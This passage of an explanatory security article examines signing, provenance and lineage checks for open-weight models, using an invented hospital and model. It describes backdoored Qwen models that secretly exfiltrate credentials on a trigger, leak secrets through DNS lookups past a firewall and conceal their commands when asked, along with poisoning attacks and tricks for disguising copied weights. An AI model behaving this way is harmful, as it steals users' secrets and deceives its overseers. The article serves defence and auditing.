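| Weight-value cosine | the weights themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers |

The kit combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1. It leaves out the tokenizer because unrelated models, such as StableLM and Pythia, can share one. According to Help Net Security, the first stage counts models with identical architecture specifications as related. This stage must compare more than the number and width of the layers, because OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 match on both and the kit correctly classifies them as unrelated.

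Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models with a threshold of 0.70. The published percentages imply these counts.

| | Kit found a relation | Kit found none |
|---|---|---|
| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

That is an accuracy of 96.4%, but the kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models. At the benchmark's rate of one false match in 56, a search for a model unrelated to any of them would produce two or three false matches. The real number is probably lower, because Cisco's benchmark deliberately included difficult pairs.

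Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, propose a method that relies on how transformers are built. Each block of the network adds a correction to its input. In the simplest case, a matrix W₁ expands the data to a larger number of hidden units and a matrix W₂ compresses it again. The method multiplies the two and splits the product into two parts:

M = W₂ · W₁ = t · I + R

Here t is the average of the numbers on the diagonal of M, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For M = (−3 1; 2 −5), t is −4 and R is (1 1; 2 −1). Training produces a strong diagonal part in every network of this type, even in unrelated models, while R depends on the particular training run. In a benchmark of small GPT-2 models, removing the diagonal part cut the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

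The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, averaged over all blocks. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. To set a threshold, the verifier compares the reference model with independently trained models of the same shape and takes the highest score. A suspect model that scores above this threshold counts as related.

| Test | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Lowest related score | Highest unrelated score |
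|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-language networks | 75 | 84 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters | 21 | 24 | 0.855 | 0.004 |
| Public models compared with Llama-2-7B | 3 | 7 | 0.336 | 0.0004 |

The score separated the two groups completely in each test. The lowest score in the last row is CodeLlama's, which Meta trained much further on code. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven unrelated models scored below 0.00005, but their list gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. CodeLlama's score is still more than 800 times higher than OpenLLaMA-7B's.

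Complete separation in these tests doesn't establish a low error rate. The 45 GPT-2 pairs come from only three original models, so they aren't 45 independent trials. With n independent models to set the threshold, the lowest false-match rate the method can guarantee is 1 in n + 1. For the seven models in the Llama test, that is 1 in 8. Thakur and Khoury therefore don't claim a specific false-positive rate.

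Comparing the weights directly also separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in the simpler benchmarks. The new method does better when somebody has disguised a copy. In some networks, a thief can multiply all the inputs to one hidden unit by 10 and divide its outputs by 10 without changing the network's answers. The thief can also reorder the hidden units. Both tricks change the weights and every digest but cancel out in M, so the lineage score stays the same. On a benchmark of small networks disguised in both ways, related pairs scored higher than unrelated ones 100% of the time with the lineage score and 80% of the time with the direct comparison.

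The method needs both sets of weights and works only if the models have the same number of layers and the same width. The score is symmetric, so it can't show which model came first. A thief can also lower the score if they accept some loss of performance. In one experiment on small networks, pushing the score down to the threshold reduced the model's performance by 1.5%.

The two tools can disagree without either being wrong. Thakur and Khoury count a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher if it started from fresh weights. Cisco's benchmark appears to count at least some distilled models as relatives, since one of its examples of an error is a 12-layer model distilled to 4 layers.

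### Why a family resemblance is not an integrity check

Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 against the base model, and Vicuna, which outside researchers made from the same family, scored 0.996. An operator couldn't use these scores to find an authorised version of Llama 2.

The score barely reacts to small changes because it measures an angle. Suppose somebody adds a change to every R matrix that is at right angles to the original and ε times as long. The score becomes

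1 / √(1 + ε²)

The result is 0.99995 for ε = 0.01 and still 0.995 for ε = 0.1, the same as for Meta's chat model. Help Net Security reports an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu in which changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters was enough for a backdoor. Neither tool's score covers the chat template, so an attacker can edit the template without affecting either score.

A lineage score is more useful for testing a claim. The hospital can convert the weights of the unsigned copy back to 16 bits and compare them with the signed Alder-7B. A score near zero means the label is false and the hospital should refuse the file. A score of 0.99 makes the label plausible but doesn't verify the copy. If the laboratory later withdraws Alder-7B, the hospital can also use the scores to search its unsigned models for relatives that might have the same fault.

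### What the law requires

The main European laws on AI and software security don't require producers to sign model files. According to Help Net Security's summary, the EU AI Act requires documentation of the training data, training method and risk assessment for high-risk systems. An unsigned document can meet this requirement. The Act also requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, but it lets the provider choose the method. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from much of the documentation required for other general-purpose models, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

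The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Its documentation form has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity and gives a secure hash as an example. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, requires manufacturers to protect programs and their settings from unauthorised changes and to draw up a bill of materials. A signed manifest is an obvious way to protect against unauthorised changes, but the Act doesn't prescribe one.

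Official security advice is more specific but not binding. In 2023 guidelines, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies advised developers to share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. Publishing only a hash satisfies this advice, but an operator then needs a trustworthy source for it. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is also voluntary and treats third-party AI components as a matter for a company's governance. A hospital that wants signatures therefore has to ask for them in its contracts.

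### Refusing unsigned models by default

Security Arsenal, a security vendor, advises companies to treat downloaded weights like executable programs and to require a valid signature before deployment. An attacker then can no longer get an altered model accepted by deleting its signature. Requiring signatures also helps other operators by giving publishers a reason to sign, which they mostly lack while every operator accepts unsigned files. A missing signature becomes a useful warning only when most honest publishers sign, as the 0.105% and 9% in the earlier example show.

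A strict default would mainly burden people who publish and study open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that such models increase transparency, let many people look for faults, and reduce market concentration. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. It also notes that open models often pass through many stages of modification, in several jurisdictions. Under a strict default, everyone who modified a model would have to sign it, and a model whose maker had lost interest would stop loading.

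A small publisher can easily sign its models, but getting onto an operator's list of accepted signers is harder. A hospital's list, for example, includes a large company from the start but not an unknown student who signs every release correctly. The hospital still needs the list, because a forger can sign models too.

Much of the conflict disappears if the default depends on where the model will run. A hospital's production servers should refuse unsigned models, with written exceptions, because a mistake there can hurt patients and signed alternatives usually exist for routine work. Hubs and general-purpose software libraries should label unsigned models but still load them, because some users, such as researchers who study backdoors, need models that no reputable publisher would sign. Operators can also help small publishers by reviewing a useful model once and adding its maker's signing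 identity to their list of trusted signers for later releases.

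## What a valid signature does not show about behaviour

Suppose the hospital avoids all these exceptions and runs the laboratory's own release of the invented Alder-7B. The signer is the expected one, all five digests match, and the status file is current. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the laboratory signed them, every check still succeeds, because a signature only shows who signed the bytes and that they haven't changed since. No number of signatures establishes how a model behaves. Behavioural testing has a different limit, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance quoted by Help Net Security: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

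### How a harmful model gets a valid signature

A dishonest producer can plant a fault in a model, omit the fault from the record, and sign the result without forging anything. It could also sign weights that become harmful only when somebody quantizes them. The risk of being identified deters a company with customers more than an unknown person signing with a new email account.

An honest producer can sign a model with a fault it doesn't know about. Language models learn from public text, including personal websites and blogs, and Anthropic points out that anyone can therefore write something that may end up in the training data. *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the 250 poisoned documents mentioned earlier were enough to poison models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more data than the smallest. Alder-7B falls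 within that range, and training it on more clean text apparently wouldn't weaken the attack.

Fine-tuning may need even fewer examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer. Ten poisoned examples made a model reliably write code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear chose the examples herself, but a company that fine-tunes on text from outsiders could include ten poisoned ones by accident. Its provenance record would list the poisoned dataset with the correct digest.

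Finally, an intruder can misuse the producer's signing identity. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), they got their own code into TanStack's release workflow, took the workflow's login token from memory, and signed through Sigstore. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so the packages would have passed even an exact check of the signer's identity. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the model developer Mistral AI. Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026) reports Mistral's statement that the attack affected some of its developer packages but not its main repositories. The packages were ordinary software, not model weights, but a laboratory that signs its weights from a similar workflow runs the same risk.

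CoSAI writes that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the artifact and the one that issues certificates. In the TanStack attack, control of the build was enough, because Sigstore, as designed, issued a certificate to whoever presented a genuine token.

Several press reports, including Xakep's, said the malicious packages had SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA explains that npm, which hosts them, provides only Level 2, which authenticates the provenance record but doesn't isolate builds from one another. Level 3 requires that isolation and keeps signing credentials out of the build's reach, which would have blocked this attack. The laboratory can apply the same principle by signing Alder-7B in a separate job that receives the finished files and runs no training code. It should also watch for unusual events, such as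 a release from a failed run. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert on such releases would have revealed the attack within minutes.

### Two planted backdoors

In 2026 two teams planted backdoors in open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The security company ProjectDiscovery did it for under $50, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) of the software company JFrog, in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, needed about three hours on one Apple computer. The secret their model stole was fake.

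| | ProjectDiscovery | Haryati and Zychlinski |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Trigger | a phrase in the user's request | a command-line tool available at the start of a conversation |
| Hidden behaviour | hands over a project's credentials | sends out a secret, then answers normally |
| Test | inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | inside the researchers' own agent, under 45 conditions |
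| Result | acted every time the phrase appeared, and never on clean prompts | did what its makers intended under all 45 conditions |
| What ordinary checks saw | normal answers | nothing in plain chat, and 12 of 12 routine tasks correct, against 11 for the original model |

The figure of 45 is the number of combinations Haryati and Zychlinski made from five tool-request formats and nine set-ups. Theft was possible in 25 of them. In the other 20, including those that lacked a secret, a network or a tool, the model was supposed to fail quietly or do nothing.

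System prompts that forbade unrequested commands failed to stop the behaviour in all 20 trials. When the researchers asked the model what it had run, it admitted nothing in 10 trials. The original model never attempted the theft in 24 control runs, so the added training caused it.

The researchers also put the model behind a firewall that allowed only name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address. The secret still got out in five of six formats. A lookup server that answered only for approved names stopped the theft and logged the attempts.

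Haryati and Zychlinski argue that file scanners would pass the model, because a safetensors file contains no program for a scanner to find. That is plausible, but they didn't run any scanners. They tested one model size and one agent, mostly with the same few opening messages, and say that larger models need their own tests.

An operator that records what its agents do has a better chance of noticing such a backdoor than ProjectDiscovery's researchers suggested when they told users that "almost nothing you run today would notice" it. The Qwen3 model's command appeared in the tool log and was identical every time. Haryati and Zychlinski also cite a study of another backdoor, SilentCall, in which a monitor that inspected each tool request caught every tested case and raised false alarms 1.73% of the time.

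Other tools look for backdoors in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger. It extracts text the model has memorized, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft doesn't present it as a solution for every backdoor. The scanner might miss triggers that aren't a single string of text. In Haryati and Zychlinski's work, the trigger was the presence of a tool, and AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes triggers that consist of many small cues.

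### After someone finds a backdoor in Alder-7B

Suppose a researcher discovers that a harmless-looking phrase makes the fictional model Alder-7B 1.0 recommend ten times the correct dose. She reports the phrase and her copy's root digest, 5be0…93c4. The laboratory hashes its archived copy, gets the same digest, and reproduces the fault, so it can't dismiss the report as describing a copy someone else altered. If her digest had been different, the search for the cause would have started with whoever supplied her copy.

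The laboratory's earlier signatures help date the fault. The training cluster signed the weights on Monday, and the release workflow signed all five files on Friday. Since the fault is in the weights and both manifests list the same weight digests, it was already there when the cluster signed. The laboratory also signed 60 checkpoints during training. If the fault persisted once it appeared, a binary search of the checkpoints finds the first bad one in at most six tests.

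Suppose this is checkpoint 41. The training log, whose digest is in the provenance record, shows that the program began reading the dataset of medical articles just after checkpoint 40. The articles are now the most likely cause, but an intruder could have altered the training program during the same interval, so the laboratory still has to examine both.

Meanwhile, operators need to find every affected copy.

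| What to look for | How to find it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The original release | search each operator's inventory for 5be0…93c4 | exact |
| Quantized copies and combinations with adapters | search their records for the same parent digest | depends on whether the records are true and complete |
| Fine-tuned models and merges without records | compare their weights with Alder-7B's | an estimate |
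| Other models trained on the same articles | search provenance records for the dataset's digest, 61fc…e8b2 | misses producers who left the dataset out |

The laboratory can't see other people's servers, so it publishes the digests and each operator searches its own servers for matches. It helps to know exactly what to look for, as a recent software incident shows. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that a tampered build of a code editor extension, version 2.1.313, was available in the Cursor editor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected and planned to contact them directly. The version number was enough to identify that build, but a digest would also distinguish a genuine file from a tampered one with the same version number.

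The laboratory then marks 5be0…93c4 as withdrawn in its status file. OpenAI made a comparable withdrawal after the TanStack attack reached two employees' accounts. According to Xakep, the company replaced its code-signing certificates and told Mac users that older versions of its desktop application would stop working after 12 June. About four weeks' notice is reasonable when a company has no sign that its certificates were misused, but the hospital should immediately stop using a model that recommends overdoses.

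Withdrawal doesn't undo earlier harm. The tampered extension's hidden connection, for example, kept running after the user closed the editor. The hospital has to review the letters Alder-7B has already drafted, which is much easier if the hospital's log records the model's root digest with every answer.

If the laboratory planted the backdoor itself, its signature is evidence against it, although the laboratory may claim that somebody stole its signing identity. The signature can't show whether that claim is true, because it identifies an account or a key, not the person using it. The laboratory also controls the status file and may refuse to withdraw the model. Operators therefore need their own lists of blocked digests and a way to receive warnings from people other than the producer.

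### What a signed test score is worth

The signed statement that Alder-7B scored 71% on the medical test is still true after this discovery, because the model did answer 71% of the questions correctly. None of the test questions contained the phrase.

A larger test doesn't necessarily help. If one question in a million contains the trigger phrase, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is the presence of a tool and the tester provides no tools, the chance is zero, however many questions there are. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

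Haryati and Zychlinski admit that their automatic check at first passed a model whose hidden behaviour depended on the wording of the system prompt, because the check used only one type of prompt.

An evaluation claim should therefore contain enough detail for a reader to see what the test could have missed.

| What the claim must name | Example for Alder-7B (invented) | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
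| The model | root digest 5be0…93c4 | a quantized copy may score differently |
| The configuration | configuration hash, with the settings file | a system prompt or a tool can change the behaviour |
| The test | digests of the questions and the scoring program | a later edition may be easier |
| The tester | an outside laboratory, paid by the producer | the reader can judge its skill and independence |
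| The result | 142 of 200 correct, in the only run | the producer could otherwise publish the best of ten runs |
| The conditions covered | single questions in plain chat, without tools | the score says nothing about other uses |
| The test's sensitivity | found 3 of 5 backdoors planted in trial copies | a pass means little if the test misses known faults |

Even without a backdoor, the precision of a test score depends on the number of questions. Alder-7B answered 142 of 200 questions correctly, or 71%. The 95% margin of error is about 6.3 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 64.7% to 77.3%. Its score meets the hospital's requirement of at least 65%, but the test is too small to show that its true rate does too.

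The last row of the table may be the most informative, but testers rarely have an incentive to report it. If a tester plants faults in copies of a model and the test finds none of them, a clean result for the real model provides almost no reassurance. Even if the test finds the planted faults, that is only weak evidence that it would find a fault someone else designed.

SLSA recommends letting a trusted verifier check many attestations and sign one summary, so each operator doesn't have to repeat the work. The summary should include the digests of the full claims. If it contains only "passed", readers won't have the conditions and limits they need to interpret the result.

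### Does signing create false confidence?

Critics of signing can cite the TanStack attack, in which the malicious packages looked entirely legitimate to developers. AutoDoc Security Notes had advised readers to check provenance because doing so would have exposed an attack on Axios, another JavaScript library, whose malicious versions had no provenance record. Its next post, *Last week I told you to check provenance*, explains that the TanStack packages would have passed that check. A busy administrator who sees "Verification succeeded" may skip tests they would have run on an unsigned model, and an attacker who takes over a trusted identity benefits from that confidence.

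A valid signature narrows down whom the hospital has to trust. Without one, a fault in Alder-7B could have come from the laboratory or from anyone who handled the files afterwards. If the signature is valid, comes from the expected identity and is checked just before loading, the only possible sources left are the laboratory's staff, data and systems. The hospital can then ask the laboratory how it screens its training data, who can start the release workflow and which tests it ran, and can put the answers in a contract. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, notes that producers of open-weight models usually don't disclose their training data, so a hospital may learn a lot from which questions a laboratory refuses to answer.

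This reply is convincing only when the hospital knows the signer. Better build systems still require trust. According to SLSA, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 shifts trust from individual developers to whoever runs the build platform.

Both sides argue from incidents rather than measurements of how operators behave. The TanStack attack is a good reason to distrust a bare "verified" badge, but it does not justify giving up signatures, since unsigned packages would have been no safer and the Axios case shows that a missing record can expose an attack. A more specific message would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Instead of "Verification succeeded", the hospital's software could display "The laboratory released these files on 2 March and has not withdrawn them. An outside tester has examined them in plain chat, but not with tools." An administrator about to connect Alder-7B to the patient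 records would then know which test was missing.
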